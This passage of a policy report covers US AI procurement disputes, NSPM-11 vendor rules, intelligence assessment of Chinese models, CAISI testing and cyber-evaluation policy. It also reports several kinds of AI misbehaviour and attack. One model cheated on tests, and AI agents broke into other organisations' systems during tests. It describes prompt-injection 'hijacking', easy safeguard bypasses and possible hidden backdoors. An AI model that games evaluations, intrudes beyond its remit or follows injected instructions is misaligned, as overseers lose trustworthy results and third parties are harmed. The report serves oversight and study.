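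The other case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping judges out of decisions about military AI during an active conflict. So the department could keep excluding Claude under that act, while Lin's order blocked it from using the other law.

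The appeals court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

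On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would give the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take it, because the court had reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

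For now, the department can keep its four intelligence agencies from using Claude. But Lin found that the Energy, State, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, which each have an intelligence office, had unlawfully cut off Anthropic. Her list doesn't include the CIA or ODNI, and it isn't clear whether either still uses Claude.

### Dependence and safe use

The government's main worry is depending on a company it can't control. In a four-page memo on 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box" owned by a hostile party. Such interference would be just as serious for an intelligence agency that relied on Claude to sort warnings of an attack.

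The evidence doesn't support the claim about sudden interference. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model after delivering it to the department's systems. It can't read the department's prompts either, so its two bans were contract terms it had no technical way to enforce. By the time Lin ruled, the government had dropped most of its argument about interference.

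The government argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy views. This is harder to rule out, because testers can try only a sample of prompts and a model trained to fail in one rare situation might pass. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its remaining argument was that Anthropic was less trustworthy than its competitors.

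Michael had a better argument about exceptions. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to either ban. An officer in a crisis can't wait for that permission. Thayer (2026) made a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's side. He argued that a vendor may criticize the government or turn down its business, but that it creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

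Anthropic argued that it understood its models' weaknesses better than its customers did. Amodei told Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help the department move to another vendor.

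A developer probably knows best where its model fails, so the reliability argument deserves weight. But the objection to existing surveillance law is a view about what the law should allow, and a company has no special expertise in that. Even so, the department could have declined Anthropic's terms and bought from someone else without trying to cut the company off from every military contractor.

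### The rules on vendor control

Trump signed NSPM-11 in June, while both cases were pending. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must also ensure that neither can materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

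The rule concerns what a company is able to do, so on a strict reading, a promise not to switch off a model isn't enough if the company runs it on its own servers and still could. Installing the model on an isolated government network removes that ability, and according to Lin, Claude already met this test on the department's systems. The rule therefore matters most for models that agencies use through a vendor's cloud. If the NSA used Mythos 5 that way, its loss of access is the kind of event the rule is meant to prevent.

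The rule protects agencies from suddenly losing a model but does little to stop their models from becoming outdated. A vendor can stop supplying new versions without disabling the old one, and in the invented example above, its customers would be four versions behind within ten months.

Section 3(b) requires the DNI, for intelligence systems, and the defense secretary and agency heads, for their own systems, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can do so for default, meaning the company failed to perform, or for convenience, meaning the government no longer wants the contract. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a company can't avoid it by supplying its model through someone else's platform.

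Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, for purposes such as urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. They must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days and can't delegate the task.

Trump didn't define "repeatedly" or "pattern", and the memorandum gives companies no procedure for answering the accusation. It is also unclear whether limits on use count. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) treats the rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the policies in section 2 don't contain the phrase "all lawful uses". An official could fairly read them as banning remote shutdown but allowing a negotiated ban on, say, domestic surveillance, though the DNI could also read them as Hegseth would.

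Michael Horowitz saw much continuity in NSPM-11 overall but was critical on this point. In his joint article with Vinh Nguyen, he asked how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Nguyen's emphasis was different. He accepted that the government needs leverage over companies whose technology it can't replace, but wrote that the memorandum leaves open who decides which uses are off limits. He wants Congress to decide.

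*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, criticized the appeals court's ruling for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain where they stand. Section 3(b) creates a similar uncertainty, because a company can't easily tell which disagreement will become part of a "pattern". Some companies may accept any terms, while others may decide to avoid intelligence work, which would leave agencies with fewer of the vendors they are supposed to bring in under section 4(a).

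The one-year limit on waivers could also be too short. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, so if the best replacement for a banned vendor had no clearance, a waiver could expire about six months before the replacement was ready. The memorandum doesn't specify whether an agency head may renew a waiver.

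## How do US agencies assess AI programs abroad?

Intelligence agencies keep almost all of their work on foreign AI secret. The DNI's annual unclassified threat assessment to Congress contains mostly conclusions, without the evidence behind them. The best public evidence comes from CAISI, which has published tests of Chinese models since September 2025. These tests are a fairly good guide to what a released model can do, but they cover little about its developer's chips, staff and unreleased models, where secret collection would add most.

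### From five bodies to one

The Action Plan recommends that the government "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is preparing a large training run. To prioritize it, a manager has to assign it linguists and satellite time that could have gone to another target, such as a missile factory. Collection means obtaining the laboratory's messages, purchase records or plans. Distribution may be the hardest part, because the person who most needs the information could be a Commerce Department official who is deciding on a chip export license and isn't cleared to know how the NSA got the information. Someone then has to write a version that protects the source and is still useful.

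The plan gave five bodies the job of assessing foreign AI programs. The intelligence agencies collect information on the programs. The Energy Department's laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, so their staff know what a big computing site needs and what tends to go wrong. CAISI can run a foreign model once its developer publishes it. The National Security Council's staff can tell agencies what the president needs to know, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House science office, can ask researchers whether a claimed breakthrough is plausible.

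In June 2026, Trump put the DNI in charge of assessing foreign AI. Under section 4(e) of the White House memorandum NSPM-11, the DNI must prioritize "the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", working with the intelligence agencies. The section doesn't mention CAISI or the Energy Department. However, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses CAISI's new name, lists the intelligence community among the bodies the center works with on evaluations.

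The order is also much broader than the plan's recommendation, which covered only frontier projects that might affect national security. Section 4(e) covers the whole "AI technology stack", which the memorandum defines as everything from chips, servers and cloud services to data labeling, models, security measures and applications. It also covers foreign governments' AI policies that threaten American national security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness". On a plain reading, that could include an ally's AI law that burdens American companies. This would be awkward because the same subsection requires the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing the DNI's findings with allies.

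A single leader makes it clearer who is responsible if the work goes badly. But the wide scope is less helpful to a manager with a limited number of linguists, because the manager could justify almost any AI target under it.

### What analysts can observe

Judging a foreign AI program requires more than one kind of evidence. The table lists the main kinds, most of which are at least partly available to people without security clearances.

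| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | how much training a laboratory could do | trade records omit smuggled chips; some chips sit idle |
| Power | the most chips a site could run | owners order extra capacity for later growth |
| Data centers | size, location, speed of construction | a laboratory can rent computers in another country |
| Staff | which skills a laboratory is buying | a famous name may contribute little |
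| Papers | methods, sometimes the hardware used | authors leave out their most valuable methods |
| Released models | abilities that anyone can test | the laboratory may have a stronger model in private |
| State use | which agencies and military units are customers | a contract may never lead to a working system |

A laboratory's accounts can also help. Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million and had doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). That is very little for a company near the frontier, but leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing, according to a November report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's select committee on the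 Chinese Communist Party. Estimating Z.ai's computing power from its revenue would therefore probably give a figure that is much too low.

State use is harder to judge from public sources. The committees devoted an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and put other material in a classified annex. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it.

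Once a developer publishes a model, its use also becomes poor evidence of the user's identity. The committees describe an attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Because anyone can download such tools, the tool's origin is weak evidence that the attacker was Chinese.

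### Estimating the size of a training run

Analysts often want to know how much computing a laboratory used to train a model, because more computing has generally produced more capable models. The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

total operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that training achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

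Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilization for 60 days. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so the total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.184 × 10^6, or about 2 × 10^25 operations.

An agency would rarely know exactly how many chips a foreign laboratory has or what utilization it achieves. It might estimate 5,000 to 20,000 chips and 25% to 50% utilization.

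| Case | Chips | Utilization | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 10,000 | 40% | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Fewer chips | 5,000 | 40% | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| More chips | 20,000 | 40% | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Lower utilization | 10,000 | 25% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Higher utilization | 10,000 | 50% | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Both low | 5,000 | 25% | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| Both high | 20,000 | 50% | 5.2 × 10^25 |

The highest total is eight times the lowest. Uncertainty about the number of chips accounts for a factor of four and uncertainty about utilization for a factor of two, so this agency should probably use its next satellite pass or informant to count chips.

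Evidence about electricity could narrow the range. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 20,000 chips need 28 megawatts. An analyst who learns that the site can draw only 12 megawatts can rule out more than about 8,600 chips. The highest total then falls from 5.2 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^25, which is a little over three times the lowest. This limit applies only if the laboratory trained the model at that one site.

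The table omits other sources of error. The laboratory might have used half its chips to serve customers or run small experiments. It might also have trained with less precise numbers, which lets many chips do about twice as many operations per second. Even a perfect estimate of computing wouldn't show how capable the model is, because two laboratories can use the same amount and get very different models, particularly if one has learned from a rival's model.

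### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first large evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, was a direct response to the Action Plan, according to NIST. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the American models did better on nearly all of them.

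| Published | Chinese model | Overall ability | Cyber ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | three from DeepSeek | behind US models on nearly all tests | among the widest gaps |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | like GPT-5, about 8 months older | solved 32% of hacking challenges; GPT-5.5 solved 71% |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | like GPT-5.2, about 6 months older | like Claude Opus 4.6, about 4 months older |
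| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | not tested | above GLM-5.2, far below the best US models |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | not the subject | the most capable open-weight model so far |

All the 2026 models in the table are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. This makes CAISI's job easier because it can run the models on its own servers.

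To turn many test scores into one measure of ability, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

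CAISI estimates the lag in months by finding an older American model with a similar score. For DeepSeek V4 this was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were only about two months old. CAISI said this was because DeepSeek had chosen its own benchmarks, and V4 did worse on some reasoning and agent tests that DeepSeek's report left out. On PortBench, a secret test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44%, against 60% for Claude Opus 4.6. V4 scored one to five points higher than Opus on all three public mathematics tests.

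The same pattern appeared in July. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, whose questions weren't available for developers to train on.

Kimi K3 is the best-documented case in cyber operations. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it jointly. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. Another test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result was running code of the attacker's choice,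 which the top models achieved on 20 of the flaws and Kimi K3 on none.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back its weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability. CAISI's assessment followed in September. Anthropic then published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that the model could build complete attacks on its own and that simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free rival look dangerous, but CAISI's finding is broadly consistent with its results.

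### Security and censorship

CAISI's tests show that security varies among Chinese models. In 2025, it found DeepSeek's models far easier than American ones to "hijack", which means hiding instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent follows them. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, did better in the July 2026 results. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against it, although CAISI's automated system for inventing new attacks broke it sooner than it broke the American models tested.

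GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. It refused most questions that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten practical attack-building tasks CAISI gave it. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Refusals matter less for an open-weight model, since a user can remove them. The House committees put the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of computing.

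The Action Plan also asked CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models echoed inaccurate party narratives four times as often as the American models. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was "highly censored in Chinese", about as much as the most censored DeepSeek model. The 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no censorship results and no tests for backdoors, which the plan also assigned to CAISI. CAISI may have done this work without publishing it, or it may have decided that hacking was more urgent.

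### How far to trust the scores

CAISI took sensible precautions when it tested DeepSeek V4. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly, and gave every model the same kind of agent software and the same limits on use.

Testing all models under the same conditions can still put some at a disadvantage. A model that needs longer to work through a problem does worse under a fixed limit, and developers usually tune the surrounding software to suit their own model. Small choices in the test setup can move scores by several points. GLM-5.2's mathematics results were 5–10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai supplied. On the Chrome test, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint report two weeks later.

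Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training models on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. Secret tests produced some of the widest gaps between DeepSeek V4 and the American models. If CAISI had used only the public science and mathematics tests, V4 would have looked level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead of it.

A single score for ability also hides differences between skills. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in hacking. UK AISI tests specific hacking skills with short tasks, and separately tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack in a simulated network. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the others because it is based on one benchmark.

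High scores can also overstate a model's ability. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 had cheated on some of its tests. A model that finds the answer to an exercise in the test environment gets the same score as one that solves it, unless someone reads the records of what the model did.

CAISI ran the capability tests with the American models' outer layer of safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but not what criminals can get from it, because the public can't switch off the safeguards on a closed American model. Anyone with some skill can remove them from GLM-5.3. The American models' advantage for attackers is therefore smaller than their lead in ability, and for some tasks the Chinese model may be the better tool.

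CAISI's independence is another concern. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the 2025 evaluation to promote American AI and credited it to "President Trump's AI Action Plan", MeriTalk reported. In October 2026, the White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The move might improve coordination with the other bodies in the Action Plan, but it would also put the testers closer to officials who want particular results, which makes outside checks more valuable.

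One such check, by the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese with American, but the leading open model was Chinese.

### Distillation, stolen models and diverted chips

Foreign developers can distill American models instead of starting from nothing. The House committees write that Chinese developers did this through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a question comes from.

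On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" of US AI models. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

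The agencies recognized distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Companies often distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The agencies object to using distillation to take another company's restricted abilities and build a competitor.

It is hard to say how much of China's progress comes from this, though the House committees say "much" of it does. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens. If a company took ten billion tokens and trained on ten trillion, the American material would be 0.1% of the total. But a long, correct solution to a hard programming problem can teach a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text, so a small share could still greatly improve particular skills.

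Evidence about individual models is weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. Similar answers don't prove distillation, because text written by American models is all over the internet, and a model trained on it could resemble them even if its developer never accessed them.

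The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results in hacking. That could be the cause if American models had refused to show Moonshot, Kimi's developer, how to build attacks, leaving it no answers to copy. Safeguards designed to stop criminals would then also slow down rivals. But Moonshot may have just put less effort into hacking than Z.ai did.

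If distillation matters as much as the committees think, Chinese models should fall further behind once American companies get better at blocking it. Analysts could watch for a wider gap over the next few releases, which would be stronger evidence than the number of tokens taken.

Stealing a model's weights would give a rival much more than distillation, because the thief gets a finished model without training one. An employee who copies the weights may also leave no trace in the company's query logs, where distillation does leave one.

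The plan also recommends that intelligence officials help the Commerce Department enforce limits on chip exports. Their help is useful mainly because trade records list only the declared buyer. An intercepted message might reveal that a company in a third country has already promised its chips to a laboratory in China, and Commerce could then inspect the company or refuse the next license. The same information would improve estimates of training runs, since analysts are most likely to miss smuggled chips.

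The administration has eased restrictions on sales of some American chips while expressing concern about China's open models, Semafor reported. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations called the combination "incoherent". For intelligence agencies, legal sales at least leave better records than smuggling does.

### Partnerships with AI companies

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 ordered partnerships to protect American AI, which were due by 3 October 2026. The NSA works on them through its AI Security Center. Besides sharing threat intelligence, agencies may offer joint research on security problems that companies can't solve alone, and technical help similar to what defense contractors get.

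Under a partnership against distillation, a company might notice thousands of new accounts asking similar questions about programming. It can block them, but it can't tell who is behind them. The NSA may recognize some of the network addresses from its work abroad and connect them to a particular laboratory. The company can then search its logs for other accounts that use the same addresses.

The agencies could also learn from the questions that a foreign laboratory asks, which are a clue to what its own model does badly and what it wants to improve. If the laboratory suddenly began asking about building cyberattacks, for instance, the agencies would benefit from knowing months before its new model appeared. The partnerships are meant for defense, but they could also help the DNI carry out section 4(e).

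Some of the work seems to have begun outside this structure. CISA and the FBI signed the September advisory with the NSA, although section 4(c) doesn't name either of them. The section only calls for agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", so several agencies could ask a company for the same logs.

The dispute with Anthropic is a bigger obstacle. Claude was one of the models the Chinese companies targeted, so Anthropic probably has some of the most useful records. The defense secretary is supposed to help protect such companies, but his department treats Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The waivers in NSPM-11 could still let the department and Anthropic share threat intelligence.

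Agencies can't force anyone to take part, and companies have reasons to hesitate. Their logs contain ordinary customers' questions, and foreign customers may not want a supplier that works closely with the NSA.

### How assessments go wrong

A country's best public model may not be its best model. During Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3, for example, the laboratory had a model that outsiders couldn't yet download. A model built for a military customer might never be released. American companies also keep stronger models to themselves, so the real gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller than a comparison of public releases suggests.

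The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, CAISI could test only older or weaker ones, and its charts would show China falling behind even if Chinese laboratories were progressing as fast as before. Secret collection would then matter much more for assessing Chinese AI.

Analysts can also exaggerate a rival's strength, and many people benefit when they do. An agency that wants faster adoption can argue that China is about to overtake the United States, and an AI company can use the same argument against regulation. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead.

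There is also pressure to find that the United States is ahead. Lutnick wanted the 2025 tests to show that American AI was dominant, which supported the administration's claim that its policies were working. Fourteen months later, the House committees concluded that the United States could no longer count on a six-month lead in critical areas such as hacking. Both could be right, since Chinese models improved a lot in between. But Lutnick was describing broad tests of DeepSeek's models, while the committees relied on a few results in one field, including Anthropic's judgment that GLM-5.3 could build attacks about as well as its own Mythos Preview. Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lead doesn't fit well with the committees' conclusion.

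A good way to test assessments is to make predictions that could prove wrong. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that American models usually led Chinese ones by about eight months. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so a Chinese model of similar ability should have arrived around December. If Anthropic's comparison is right, GLM-5.3 reached that level in August, at least in building attacks, and the eight-month estimate was too long for the skill that worries the NSA most. The DNI's analysts could score their secret estimates the same way each time a Chinese laboratory releases a model.

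## Who tests frontier models for national security risks, and how?

CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission. But the leading American developers keep their best models on their own servers, so government testers need the companies' cooperation, especially before a release. CAISI arranges most of this testing through voluntary agreements. Since June 2026, the NSA's director has been responsible for deciding, using a secret standard, which models are good enough at hacking to need extra scrutiny.

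### CAISI and its partners

Under the Action Plan, CAISI leads the tests, developers take part voluntarily, and other agencies supply experts on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI's staff know how to measure what a model can do, but they are unlikely to know whether the model's advice on enriching uranium is correct, whereas someone at an Energy Department laboratory would know.

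CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Those agreements covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks. New agreements in 2026 also allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It appears to have published only a small share of them, so outsiders can't tell how often it found something serious.

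The experts from other agencies work together through TRAINS, CAISI's interagency taskforce. This probably saves time, because a nuclear physicist and an NSA hacker can contribute questions to the same evaluation without their agencies each negotiating with the developer. But TRAINS has no known power to require a developer to provide a model.

### How an evaluation works

Testers start with a specific threat because "is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. For example, they might ask whether a model would let an amateur break into a hospital's network and lock its files.

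For this question, the testers might build 40 simulated hospital networks, each with hidden weaknesses, and decide in advance what counts as a break-in. They should keep the networks off the internet so that the model can't look up the answers or attack anyone real. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each confirmed that their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests.

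Next, the testers need access to the model, preferably both the version customers get and one with reduced safeguards, which developers already supply to CAISI. They also need people to compare the model with, because a score of 35% means little unless the testers know how an expert would have done.

Here are invented results for the hospital test.

| Attacker | Networks breached, out of 40 |
|---|---|
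| Professional security testers | 24 (60%) |
| Amateurs alone | 2 (5%) |
| Amateurs with the ordinary version | 4 (10%) |
| Amateurs with the version without safeguards | 22 (55%) |
| Model without safeguards, working alone | 14 (35%) |

Without safeguards, the model makes amateurs almost as good as professionals at breaching networks. With safeguards, it helps them breach only two more networks than they could alone, a difference that might be due to chance. The model is therefore dangerous mainly if its safeguards fail or someone steals it.

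A low success rate can also mislead. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. A model that fails all 20 of its test attempts may still be unsafe. At the 95% confidence level, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, which would give an attacker with 20 attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and a failed one may alert the hospital, so the 88% and 95% figures are on the high side. But attempts by an AI model are cheap, and testers who run only a few can easily miss a real danger.

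Biological tests are harder to design because testers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. They use substitutes instead, such as harmless organisms or questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, so the results are weaker evidence about a real attack.

The testers then have to interpret the results. A model that helps criminals find weaknesses in a hospital's systems will also help the hospital's staff find them, so the testers have to consider who would benefit first. They report their conclusions to the developer, which can strengthen the safeguards, limit the first customers or delay the release. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer officially decides whether to take any of these steps.

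### What has to stay secret

Some of this testing can't be public. An NSA test might use an attack method that the agency has seen a foreign service use, so publishing the test would reveal what the NSA knows. A set of questions about nuclear bomb design, with the correct answers marked, would itself be a guide to building a bomb.

Test results can be just as sensitive. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive classified government systems during a test, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). A detailed report would have shown attackers what to target until the weaknesses were fixed.

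The case for a secret threshold is weaker. A company that doesn't know the score at which a model counts as dangerous can't plan a release around it, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats every company alike. If the NSA published the score, however, a developer might train its model to fall just short of it, and foreign laboratories would learn what worries the agency. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the government will share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

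### Published results

Most of CAISI's published figures on American models come from tests of Chinese models that included American ones for comparison. In the joint tests with Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack. A real network may be harder to break into, because staff can notice an intruder and respond.

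An average of 28.5 also leaves only 3.5 steps for a better model to show improvement. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described this as a general problem and reported that Irregular, a company that tests models for developers and governments, had released a new cyber benchmark in late June. The NSA will need to regularly replace any threshold it bases on a fixed set of tasks for the same reason.

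The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, tested safeguards in November 2026. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that GAO investigators developed detailed plans for terrorist attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The added danger depends on what the investigators could have found without a chatbot. But the test shows that, more than a year after the White House published its plan, a determined user could get around the safeguards on products sold by four of the largest developers.

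### How Mythos changed the policy

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected institutions instead of releasing it to the public, because it feared that people would misuse the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. These institutions could use the same ability to fix their own systems before similar models became widely available.

The Trump administration had until then mostly resisted anything that looked like regulation of AI models. According to the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, the arrival of models like Mythos prompted it to change course. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) attributed the change to these models' ability to find unknown weaknesses, write working attacks and carry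 out complex operations with very little human help.

The government also had a practical problem with Mythos, because a private company was deciding which defenders got it first. CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, received full access only around 10 June, two months after the first customers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, added that the White House still hadn't set clear rules for how CISA should use it.

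### The order of 2 June

Trump responded by signing *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build a new testing system. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, among others.

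The first part of the system is a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it.

The second part is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development is likely to qualify. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks. The company and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

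The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access, so customers of a company that follows every step could wait much longer than a month. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

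Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This limit is fairly narrow. It stops officials from using the new testing system as the legal basis for a license, but Section 5 leaves every department's existing powers intact, including export controls.

### Ten days later

The Commerce Department used that power on 12 June. The administration put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a demonstration that users could remove the safeguards on Anthropic's models, according to the America First Policy Institute. Fable 5 was a weaker version of Mythos for general release. The controls covered foreign access, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

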